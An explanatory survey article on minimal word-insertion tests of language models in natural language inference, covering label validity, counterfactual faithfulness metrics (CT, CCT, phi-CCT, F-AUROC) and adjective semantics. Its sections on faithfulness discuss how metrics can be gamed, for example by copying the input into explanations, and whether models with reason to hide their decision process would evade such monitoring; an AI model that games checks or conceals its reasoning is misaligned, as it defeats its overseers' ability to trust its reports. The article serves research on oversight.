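# When minimal input edits validly test model reasoning: what the semantics of modifiers shows

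## What an edit test assumes about the edited sentence

Researchers often test a language model by changing one word of its input and seeing whether its answer changes. Many of these tests use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on the pavement" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument". Adding "red" before "guitar" preserves the entailment, but adding "imaginary" there instead breaks it, because a man miming guitar chords is not playing an instrument. Leaving the original premise unchanged and adding "red" before "instrument" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral, because the guitar could be any colour.

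Each of these insertions is a minimal edit, a change of one word or short phrase that leaves the rest of the input alone. The correct label for an input, edited or not, is the answer a competent reader should give to it. Inserting "red" before "guitar" is an answer-preserving edit, since the correct label is entailment before and after. Inserting "imaginary" before "guitar" or "red" before "instrument" is an answer-changing edit. A flip is a change in the model's answer after an edit. It is justified if the correct label changed to the model's new answer, and unjustified otherwise. A tester who counts flips without checking the correct label therefore counts correct responses together with errors.

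### The three labels and the shared scene

Much of the evidence on edit tests comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how its 570,152 sentence pairs were built from photo captions. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples in the instructions included "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

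Captions help settle whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, which the three labels alone leave open. Suppose the premise says a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same boat, and are neutral if they are not. Bowman and colleagues saw a problem with either assumption. If annotators never assume a shared event, contradictions arise only between broad universal claims. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts an unrelated sentence about someone's lunch. Captions make it natural to assume a shared event because both sentences describe one photo. An annotator who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can safely write about the same dog.

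This same-scene convention is still used without photos. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, told the annotators of a new Hebrew dataset to follow it, and noted that it arose from the caption procedure rather than from a written rule. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, had expected it to cause disputes outside captions and were surprised that their annotators agreed about as well as SNLI's. Labels still depend on the convention. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, cite an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, but the label would probably be neutral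 if the two sentences weren't assumed to share a scene.

When a tester inserts a word, the correct label can depend on this convention. If the guitar in the premise is black and the tester makes the hypothesis "A man is playing a red guitar", the correct label is contradiction for a reader who assumes one scene and neutral for a reader who does not. Neutral is also the label on which SNLI's annotators agreed least. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. This is a problem for edit tests because adding an adjective to an entailed hypothesis will often make the pair neutral.

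Captions also carry a less-noticed assumption, that what they describe is possible, since they describe real photos. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) works out what follows from this. On one reading of the labels, entailment is □(a → b) and contradiction is □(a → ¬b), where a is the premise, b is the hypothesis and □ means "in every possible situation". Another reading adds to both the condition ◇a, that the premise is true in some possible situation. The two readings give the same label for any possible premise, but different labels when an edit makes the premise impossible, as "motionless" does in "A motionless man is running". The first reading then makes every hypothesis both entailed and contradicted, while the second makes every hypothesis neutral. If its workers followed the instructions, SNLI contains no impossible premises, so its examples don't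 show a model how to label them, but a program that inserts adjectives at random can produce them.

### What the tests are for

Edit tests mostly measure robustness and faithfulness. Robustness is how consistently a model gives the same answer when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately a model's explanation reports what determined its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person.

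Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B a premise about people in a carriage pulled by four horses, with the hypothesis that the horses are scrawny. The model answered neutral. After they inserted "joyous" before "horses", it answered contradiction and explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. Joyous horses can be scrawny, so neither the new answer nor the reasoning behind it is justified. The explanation may still be an accurate report of what changed the model's answer.

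People who oversee AI systems have practical uses for both measurements. A hospital needs to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on a detail that has no bearing on the illness. Siegel and colleagues argue that if explanations are faithful, overseers can scan them for things they disapprove of, such as racial bias, deception or power-seeking. If an explanation merely sounded right, overseers would miss all of these. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a model's written chain of thought (CoT) can support oversight by measuring how well a predictor who reads it can guess the model's answer to a slightly different input. Edits are now also used in training. The method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model when its explanation mentions a changed part of the input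 if and only if the change influenced the decision. A wrong assumption about the edits would then distort the model's training as well as its score.

### Four uses of an edit

Testers use minimal edits in at least four ways, and each way rests on a different assumption.

| Use | What the tester does | What the test assumes | How the tester reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Changes something that should not matter | The correct label stays as it was | Any flip is an error |
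| Contrast test | Changes something that should matter | The correct label changes to a known new label | Any answer other than the new label is an error |
| Explanation-mention test | Inserts a word and, if the model flips, looks for the word in its new explanation | The word moved the model | A flip with no mention of the word is a sign of unfaithfulness |
| Effect test | Changes one factor, such as a patient's gender, across many inputs | Only the intended factor changed | The rate of flips measures how much the model depends on that factor |

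An edit is valid for a particular test if it meets the assumption that test relies on. It therefore makes little sense to call an edited sentence valid without naming the test.

Invariance tests check whether a model reacts to changes it should ignore, so the edit must preserve the correct label. Contrast tests check whether the model misses changes that matter, so the edit must change the correct label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same distinction for training data, where edits that preserve the label keep a model from becoming over-sensitive and edits that flip it reduce under-sensitivity. The other two uses of edits don't directly require the correct label to change or stay the same. An explanation-mention test requires that the edited word affected the model's output. An effect test requires that the edit change only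 the property being studied, which is hard to ensure because swapping "he" for "she" changes the wording as well as the patient's gender.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one edit both passes and fails. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with the rest of his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly answered neutral, since the premise doesn't establish the man's height. The edit inserted "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis. The model then switched to contradiction and explained that a man is not a tall person, without mentioning the colour.

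Inserting "blue" looks valid for an explanation-mention test, because the model's prediction changed and its explanation left "blue" out. The same edit is invalid for an invariance test, because the correct label changed too. A black suit is not a blue one, so a reader who assumes that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene should also move from neutral to contradiction. A robustness score that counted the change as an error would penalise a correct prediction. The edit would work in a contrast test if the tester had worked out the new label beforehand. That takes some care, since another member of the symphony could be tall and dressed in blue, and only the same-scene convention makes the tall person the man in black. The edit is a poor measure of the effect of suit colour because the original hypothesis mentioned no colour, so inserting one also adds a claim.

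### From hand-written edits to automatic ones

When minimal edits became popular, people wrote or checked most of them. Three papers between September 2019 and May 2020 established this practice. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise movie reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label would apply, with no unnecessary changes. For each of 2,500 SNLI pairs, the workers edited the premise and, separately, the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels. Three other workers then checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. After training on only the original pairs, the 2018 language model BERT was more than 30 percentage points less accurate on pairs with revised premises than on the originals.

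Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit the test items, preferably the people who had made the dataset. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test item, most of them with a different correct label, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every variant right. The researchers built such sets for ten datasets, which took about a person-week per 1,000 items, and found that model performance was up to 25% lower on them. They distinguished contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are meant to change the model's answer while the correct label stays the same. They were also doubtful about automating the edits, because a program that could change an item's correct label would in most cases already have to be able to do the task.

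*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a testing kit that borrows its method from software engineering. Its invariance tests check that a prediction stays the same after a change that preserves the label, and its directional tests check that a prediction moves in the expected way after a change that should affect it. When the researchers switched place names in tweets about airlines, five sentiment models wrongly changed their predictions in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases. Users of CheckList write templates and can filter the words that a language model suggests to fill them. Another test checks whether a model treats "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" as different questions, since the adjective changes the meaning. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, failed on 78.0% of such pairs.

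Hand-editing is expensive, which is the reason Le, Lal and Howard (2023) give in *COCO-Counterfactuals* for automating it. Some programs are very simple, such as a baseline from Atanasova and colleagues that draws random adjectives and adverbs from WordNet, a lexical database. Others also filter their edits. Keinan and Tsarfaty used rules to swap names, shift numbers or replace adjectives with their antonyms, and kept an edit only if a language model judged it grammatical and contradictory. Of 75,344 entailed hypotheses, 40% yielded a contradiction that passed this filter. Language models now write edits as well. In *iFlip* (2026), a model revises its edit over several rounds, which nearly doubled the label flip rate of methods that edit in one pass. Such studies call an edit "valid" if it flips the label, but an edit can do that and still be unsuitable for a particular test. Kalyvas, Filandrianos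 and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit inputs to change their own predictions, and the larger models succeeded much more often.

When a test set has thousands of edited sentences, nobody reads each one to decide what its label should now be. Keinan and Tsarfaty's two annotators, for instance, each labelled 315 pairs from a test set of 12,613.

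### Four views of what makes an edit valid

With fewer people checking the sentences, researchers need another reason to trust an edit, and they disagree about what it should be. One view, which underlies the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues, is that only the model's change of answer matters. On this view, a faithful explanation should mention any word that changed the model's answer, whatever the correct label has become. A second view, from formal semantics, is that rules of meaning determine whether an edit can be trusted, based on the kind of modifier and where it is inserted. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) work in this tradition, and found in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* that popular NLI models represent the relevant properties of a sentence position only weakly. Others hold that only readers in context can judge an edit, since what a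 modifier adds depends on what people already take for granted about the scene. Chen and colleagues found that annotators disagree more where they cannot safely assume a shared context, which gives this view some support but also suggests that readers will not always agree. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit needs a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, for comparison, because a model that changes its answer when someone merely rewords the question may change it after a targeted edit for the same reason.

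## The view that only the model's change of answer matters

Explanation-mention tests never use the correct label of the edited input. Their designers think the change in the model's answer is enough, because a model can respond to words that would make no difference to a competent reader.

### The case for leaving the correct label out

Jacovi and Goldberg made the general argument in 2020, three years before the counterfactual test appeared. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* they advised researchers to keep human labels out of faithfulness evaluation, because people need explanations of a model's wrong answers as much as of its right ones. A score that depends on the correct label partly measures whether the model did what people think it should do, and so partly measures plausibility. They also advised against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because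 anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They wrote that if the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, this may be the worst case.

A word that changes one model's answer may also have no effect on another's, so *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* had to build a separate dataset for each model. Nobody can write an answer key for such a test in advance. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that the words that change a model's answer may differ from the words a person would expect to change it, and that the only way to find them is to try them.

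Many practical settings have no agreed correct label. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions but never appear in its written reasoning. A language model proposes candidate factors, the program varies the inputs to test them, and statistical tests identify which ones affect the decisions. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search recovered the gender and race biases that earlier researchers had found by hand in hiring decisions. It also found new ones, including Spanish fluency and the formality of the applicant's writing. An overseer who wants to know whether formality affected a hiring decision, and whether the model's reasoning left it out, doesn't need to know who should have been hired.

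The view applies even to edits that break the task. In the dataset ComVE, a model sees two sentences and must pick the one that violates common sense. After a random insertion, both sentences might violate it, or neither, leaving the question without a correct answer. Siegel and colleagues kept such items in their 2025 study. They were scoring explanations rather than accuracy, and they argued that knowing a model's reasons is still important, perhaps especially so, when inputs are confusing or ambiguous. This seems right as far as it goes, since a model in use will receive muddled inputs and its overseers will want an accurate account of what it did with them.

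### How the counterfactual test works

Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, the counterfactual test (CT). The model first gives an answer and an explanation for an input x. The tester inserts a word, or a few adjacent words, to make a new input x′, and runs the model again. The test marks the new explanation as unfaithful when two conditions hold:

answer(x′) ≠ answer(x), and explanation(x′) contains none of the inserted words.

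The correct label appears in neither condition.

The researchers found insertions in two ways. In the random version, a program identifies the nouns and verbs in the input and picks four positions at random. At each position it tries four words from WordNet, adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs, which makes 16 edited versions of each input.

The second way uses a trained editor. The researchers hid one to three consecutive words in an input and trained the editor to restore them, given the label the tested model had predicted. The editor thus learned which words tend to go with which label. For the test, they gave it a label the model had *not* predicted and had it propose four insertions at each of four random positions. Its suggestions are closer to the dataset's vocabulary than random WordNet words are, and the search is directed toward a particular new answer.

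A program checks whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word by searching the text for it. This would miss a paraphrase, so one of the researchers read 100 test items for each model and found no paraphrases. Siegel and colleagues noted in 2025 that the check also counts a mention when the explanation calls the word irrelevant, and that it doesn't penalize illogical explanations. They tried using language models as more discerning judges, but early results suggested that this could introduce other errors.

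Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to T5-base, a small language model from 2020, after training versions of it to answer questions and imitate human explanations. They used three datasets: ComVE, e-SNLI (SNLI with human-written explanations) and CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three possible answers. They compared four setups, which differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the model was given the answer before writing the explanation. No setup was consistently more faithful than the others. The table shows the range across all four.

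| Dataset | Source of insertions | Inputs where some insertion changed the answer | Share of these where the explanation omitted the word | Such omissions as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Random | 35–39% | 54–60% | 20–23% |
| e-SNLI | Editor | 50–60% | 41–53% | 23–27% |
| e-SNLI | Both together | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | Random | 39–52% | 76–84% | 33–42% |
| CoS-E | Editor | 50–54% | 75–86% | 39–46% |
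| CoS-E | Both together | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | Random | 34–42% | 74–83% | 26–31% |
| ComVE | Editor | 47–51% | 67–80% | 31–40% |
| ComVE | Both together | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The flip rates look high partly because the program had 16 attempts at each input and needed only one to succeed. The chance that a single random word changes the answer is lower, and more attempts would raise the flip rates further. On e-SNLI, explanations omitted the random words more often than the editor's words, and Atanasova and colleagues suspected that this was because the random words were rare in the dataset. If so, some omissions may show only that a small model seldom writes words like "semi-formal", regardless of whether the word affected its answer.

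### What a flip proves

The researchers acknowledged a more basic difficulty, that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, which then determines the answer. They held that a good explanation should still point to the inserted word, because inserting it changed the answer. They also guessed that such cases are rare, especially when the tester adds words instead of deleting them, but left the question for later work.

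In a related objection, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, because they do not examine the model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues answered in 2024 that a change in output does show that the model's reasoning depends on the inserted word in that context. They added that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test. One method was used to find out what a model "knew" from its internal activations, but later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

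The reply is right that the answer would not have changed without the inserted word. In later versions of the test, the model always chooses its most probable output, so chance plays no part, and the inserted word is the only difference between the two inputs. But a word can change the answer without being a reason for the new one, just as a cough during an exam might cause a student to misread a question. The view must also assume that explanations should report every such influence. The test does not check whether any harmless rewording would have had the same effect.

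The score is also incomplete by design, because it covers only the reasons behind answers that changed, and only the changes that the search found. Atanasova and colleagues warned that a model could pass perfectly and still write unfaithful explanations. An explanation that omits the inserted word may still correctly report other factors in the answer, since no explanation can list everything. The researchers asked readers not to treat the percentages as an overall estimate of unfaithfulness.

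A one-word edit can fail to detect a reason the model uses. Suppose an input already contains enough to settle the answer, and the tester inserts a word that supplies a second, equally good reason for it. The answer will barely change, so the new word will appear unimportant even if the model gives it as much weight as the first reason.

### Why copying the input earns a perfect score

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The copy always includes the inserted word, so the test never finds an omission and the unfaithfulness rate is 0%, but the explanation doesn't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a useful explanation must mention influential words and leave out the others.

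In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what influenced its answers. To show that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable (taking 1 as the best score), they imagine a model that picks its answers at random and copies its input as an explanation. Whenever an answer changes, the explanation contains the inserted word, so the model scores 1 even though the word had no effect on its answer.

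A different scoring rule produces high scores for another poor reason. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which carries the test over to models that take images as well as text, computes one version of the score over all examples:

score = 1 − (number of flips with no mention) / (number of examples).

An example where the answer doesn't change can never count as a failure. If only two answers in 100 change, and neither explanation mentions the edit, the model still scores 0.98. The researchers therefore also report how often explanations mention the edit when the answer does change.

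### Correlating mentions with influence

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) as a remedy. It tests whether explanations mention influential words *more often* than words with little influence, and it measures influence by how far the model's probabilities move instead of by whether the answer changes. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the top answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though the second word has far more effect.

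They measure the movement with total variation distance (TVD). If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the labels before and after the insertion, then

TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|.

In the "joyous horses" example, Llama 2 70B gave entailment a probability of 0.1%, neutral 75.0% and contradiction 23.6% before the insertion. Afterward, the figures were 0.1%, 4.9% and 94.4%. (They add up to slightly less than 100% because the model gives other outputs a little probability.) The differences are 0, 70.1 and 70.8 percentage points. Half their sum is about 70 points, so the TVD is 0.70. The TVD ranges from 0, when the probabilities don't change, to 1, when the model shifts all its probability to other labels.

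The CCT is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the TVD of each insertion and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. Since one of the two variables has only two values, the formula simplifies to

CCT = (T₁ − T₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

where T₁ is the average TVD of the words that explanations mentioned, T₀ is the average for the words they omitted, s is the standard deviation of all the TVDs, and p is the share of words mentioned.

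Suppose four insertions have TVDs of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which makes s about 0.26. If the explanations mention only the first two words, T₁ is 0.6, T₀ is 0.1, and the CCT is 0.5 / 0.26 × 0.5, or about 0.96. If they mention the first and third words instead, T₁ is 0.4, T₀ is 0.3, and the CCT falls to about 0.19. A model that copies its input into its explanations gets no credit for doing so, because it mentions all four words and leaves no omitted words to compare them with.

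Siegel and colleagues first tried the measure on Meta's Llama 2 models. They showed each model 20 worked examples with human explanations and had it continue the pattern. They used ECQA instead of CoS-E; ECQA has five options per question and longer explanations. The models answered before explaining in one condition and explained before answering in the other. The test works with both orders because it measures whether an explanation reflects what influenced the answer. It does not measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, a separate question that makes sense only when the reasoning comes first.

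The two scores disagreed most on ECQA. When the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, answered before explaining, its ECQA explanations omitted an influential word only 24% of the time, against 29% on e-SNLI and 70% on ComVE. They were therefore its most faithful explanations by the original test, but its least faithful by the CCT, where they scored 0.083, compared with 0.172 on ComVE and 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they included most inserted words whether or not the words had mattered. This repetition is a mild, natural form of the copying strategy, and it improved their score on the original test.

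The largest model also had the highest CCT on all three datasets, but the two smaller models did not differ consistently. When they answered first, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.245 on e-SNLI and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.227.

### Two simpler measures and 75 models

In a 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, the newest from early 2025. Of these, 41 had been trained to follow instructions and 34 only to predict text. The CCT was awkward to use at this scale because it requires the model's probabilities, which companies often do not reveal. The researchers therefore tried a version that records only whether the answer changed. They call it the phi-CCT, after the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores across their experiments, while the original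 counterfactual test accounted for 9%. The probabilities mentioned in the title of the 2024 paper therefore made rather little difference to the overall score. Most of the improvement over the original test came from counting the mentions of words that had no influence.

The phi-CCT has a weakness of its own, which it shares with the CCT. It depends on how often insertions change the answer, and this reflects the tester's choice of words as well as the model. Let h be the share of influential words that explanations mention (the score on the original test) and let a be the share of uninfluential words that they mention. Let k be the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Then

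phi-CCT = √k (h − a) / √[(kh + a)(k(1 − h) + 1 − a)].

A wordy model might mention 80% of influential words and 20% of the others, while a terse one mentions 40% and 2%. If influential and uninfluential words are equally common, the wordy model scores 0.60 and the terse one 0.47. If there is only one influential word for every 100 others, the wordy model scores 0.15 and the terse one 0.25. The order reverses even though neither model's behaviour has changed, because when influential words are rare, needless mentions outnumber useful ones even at a modest rate.

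Real data look much more like the second case. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. By both correlation measures, this model seemed more faithful when told to be concise than when told to be comprehensive.

Their solution, F-AUROC, treats each explanation as a guess about whether the inserted word was influential. The researchers ask for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one condition that gives no instruction about length. They plot h against a for each level, draw the tightest convex boundary around these points and the corners of the graph that any model could reach trivially, and measure the area underneath. An area of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means they perfectly separate influential words from the others. A model that could write in both the wordy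 and the terse styles just described would have an F-AUROC of about 0.83, however rare the influential words were.

The study's main finding is that larger and more accurate models score as more faithful. Within each family, F-AUROC rose with model size. All the measures rose with accuracy on the unedited questions, and F-AUROC tracked it most closely. This trend is much firmer than the one in Llama 2 because it holds across many families and several ways of scoring. The researchers cautioned that on everyday common-sense tasks, a capable model may have no conflict between sounding plausible and being faithful. They also doubted that the result would carry over to models with a reason to hide how they decide.

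Instruction training had no clear effect. Instruction-trained models did better by phi-CCT on ECQA, and the others did better on e-SNLI. Much of the difference seems to come from the length of the explanations. Models without instruction training copied the style of the human examples, which were short on e-SNLI and long on ECQA, so they mentioned fewer words on the first dataset and more on the second.

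*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* has since used the same idea to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Exactly half the insertions in the data changed the answer, so that the models could not do well by always mentioning the inserted word or never mentioning it. The models first learned to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen, but the models still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations. Rewarding the explanations directly worked better, and the models reached phi-CCT scores of 0.54 and 0.40 for random insertions. The reward never involved a correct label.

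The researchers identified the influential words once, before training, and did not update the list as the models changed. Some of these gains may therefore come from the models' answers drifting towards the old list rather than from better reporting.

### What the naturalness filters check

Random insertion often produces nonsense, so all three of these later studies use a language model to filter it out. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tried 20 candidate words at each of four positions, had the chat version of Llama 2 70B judge the results, and kept the top 20% for each input. For the 2025 study, they used Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge and found that many sentences in the top 20% were still highly unnatural. They therefore kept only the top 5%, and tested 20,000 insertions on each dataset. The training study generates several candidates for each input and keeps the one that a language model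 ranks as most natural and coherent.

Stricter filtering addresses one complaint about the original test, that a model's reaction to gibberish is weak evidence of how it normally reasons, but it does not keep the correct label fixed. In both the 2024 and 2025 studies, the judge is asked whether the longer sentence still makes sense, and the instructions include the sentence "It's fine if the added word changes the meaning of the sentence." Such a filter should accept "A tall person in a blue suit", which makes sense, even though the suit in the premise is black.

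The judge could not have detected a changed label. In NLI, the label applies to a pair of sentences, and the judge receives only one of them, with and without the new word.

With a tighter filter, an even larger share of the edits that pass might change the correct answer. An adjective that suits its noun often adds a definite claim about the scene, whereas a reader may not know how to interpret a bizarre one. Nobody has measured this in these studies, and the view behind the test doesn't require it. Accordingly, the tables of sample inputs in the 2024 and 2025 papers have a column for the true class, which the researchers filled in for each original input and left blank for each edited one.

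## The view that meaning rules decide: kinds of adjectives and adverbs

Invariance and contrast tests, unlike explanation-mention tests, depend on whether an edit changed the correct label. Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to study meaning, offers a way to tell without asking a reader. On this view, someone who knows what kind of adjective a word is ("skilful" is one kind, "alleged" another) and where it will go in the sentence can work out how it will affect the correct label before running any model.

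### Four kinds of adjective

The standard classification of adjectives compares the set of things a noun picks out with the set the whole phrase picks out. For example, ‖surgeon‖ is the set of surgeons, and ‖skilful surgeon‖ is the set of skilful surgeons. In *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, the linguist Barbara Partee (2007) defines four kinds of adjective in these terms.

An adjective A is *intersective* if, for every noun N,

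‖A N‖ = ‖A‖ ∩ ‖N‖.

Blond surgeons are the people who are both blond and surgeons. If Francis is a blond surgeon and a violinist, then Francis is a blond violinist. "Carnivorous", "rectangular" and "French" work the same way.

An adjective is *subsective* if

‖A N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖.

Every skilful surgeon is a surgeon, so "skilful" is subsective. Intersective adjectives are subsective too, but "skilful" is not intersective, because a skilful surgeon who is also a violinist may play the violin badly.

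*Privative* adjectives, such as "counterfeit" and "fake", exclude the noun:

‖A N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅.

On this definition a fake gun is not a gun. (Partee herself argues that readers stretch the noun to cover fakes, and that no adjective is really privative.) *Plain non-subsective* adjectives, such as "alleged" and "potential", leave open whether the noun applies, so an alleged thief may or may not be a thief.

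"Small" seems to fail the test for intersective adjectives, just as "skilful" does, because a small elephant is an animal but not a small animal. Partee credits the philosopher Hans Kamp with a different explanation, that adjectives like "tall" are intersective but vague, with a standard that depends on context. She supports it by keeping the noun fixed and changing the rest of the sentence. A really tall snowman built by a two-year-old can be much shorter than a really tall one built by linguistics students, so something other than the noun must set the standard. The two kinds of adjective also take different prepositions, as in "skilful *as* a surgeon" and "tall *for* a mountain in this region".

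The distinction affects edits whenever the hypothesis has a broader noun than the premise, as NLI hypotheses often do. Take the premise "A man is feeding an elephant" and the hypothesis "A man is feeding a grey animal". The label is neutral, and inserting "grey" before "elephant" changes the label to entailment. If the hypothesis is instead "A man is feeding a small animal", inserting "small" before "elephant" does not, because even a small elephant is large for an animal.

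### Why semanticists treat adjectives as functions

In the simplest theory, every adjective names a set, and an adjective-noun phrase names the overlap between that set and the noun's set. This works for "blond thief" but not for "alleged thief", because there is no set of alleged things to overlap with the set of thieves.

Partee traces the usual remedy to work by Kamp and Terence Parsons around 1970, and to similar work by Romaine Clark. The logician Richard Montague adopted Kamp and Parsons's proposal. On this approach, an adjective is a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the whole phrase. "Alleged" takes the property of being a thief and returns the property of having been accused of being a thief, so the analysis doesn't need a set of alleged things.

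The function has to work on properties because sets carry too little information. Suppose that all the surgeons in a town play the violin and nobody else there does. The surgeons and the violinists are then the same set, and a function that received only that set would have to return the same people for "skilful surgeon" as for "skilful violinist". But a skilful surgeon may be a poor violinist. The property of being a surgeon includes what it takes to be one in other possible situations as well as in this one, so it differs from the property of being a violinist even when the same people have both.

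Montague wanted one type of meaning for each grammatical category, so he gave "blond" the same type as "alleged". Partee describes this strategy as "generalizing to the worst case". It has a cost. A function from properties to properties could return anything at all, so the general theory no longer explains why a blond surgeon is a surgeon. Semanticists restore such inferences with *meaning postulates*, rules that they attach to particular words or classes of words. For "skilful", the postulate is

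∀x ∀P [skilful(P)(x) → P(x)],

or in words, whatever is a skilful P is a P. "Former" can have a postulate strong enough to serve as a definition:

∀x ∀P [former(P)(x) ↔ (PAST(P(x)) & ¬P(x))].

A former senator was once a senator and is not one now. "Alleged" has no postulate.

In 1995, Kamp and Partee arranged the four kinds in a hierarchy from intersective to privative adjectives. Partee later observed that the postulates don't form a single scale. Intersective adjectives are a subset of subsective ones, which are a subset of all adjectives, but no privative adjective is subsective.

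All the predictions come from the postulates. The general theory gives the form of a rule, but somebody still has to decide which words it applies to, so a tester who screens edits by rule needs a dictionary that records those decisions.

### What each kind predicts for an edit

In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch used the classes to predict NLI labels and compared the predictions with people's judgments, which they matched poorly for the non-subsective kinds. They considered both insertion, where only the hypothesis contains the adjective, and deletion, where only the premise does. If the premise and hypothesis are both "Ann is a surgeon", the correct label is entailment. Adding an adjective to the hypothesis then produces an insertion pair, and adding one to the premise produces a deletion pair.

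| Kind of adjective | Example | Insertion: "Ann is a surgeon", so "Ann is a(n) … surgeon"? | Deletion: "Ann is a(n) … surgeon", so "Ann is a surgeon"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | blond | Neutral | Entailment |
| Subsective but not intersective | skilful | Neutral | Entailment |
| Plain non-subsective | alleged | Neutral | Neutral |
| Privative | fake | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Entailment under deletion follows directly from the subset formula, whatever the noun. But the neutral label under insertion is only a default, because the formula allows the two sets to be equal. For example, every surgeon is human, so "Ann is a surgeon" entails "Ann is a human surgeon". The premise may also conflict with the new word, as the black suit did with "blue". A rule based only on the adjective's class would get both cases wrong.

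The contradictions need a further assumption when the sentence does not identify a particular person or thing. "Ann is a fake surgeon" contradicts "Ann is a surgeon" outright, but "Ann bought a fake watch" contradicts "Ann bought a watch" only if both sentences are about the same purchase, since she could have bought one of each. In such cases, the contradiction that the table attributes to "fake" depends partly on the same-scene convention.

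Whether an adjective like "former" excludes its noun can depend on the tense of the sentence. *A Dictionary of Nonsubsective Adjectives* (Nayak, Kowarsky and colleagues, 2014) separates privative adjectives that shift the time, such as "former", from those that negate the noun altogether, such as "fake". In the present tense, both kinds exclude the noun. In the past tense, "The former president signed the treaty" may describe someone who signed it while in office, and then "The president signed the treaty" is also true.

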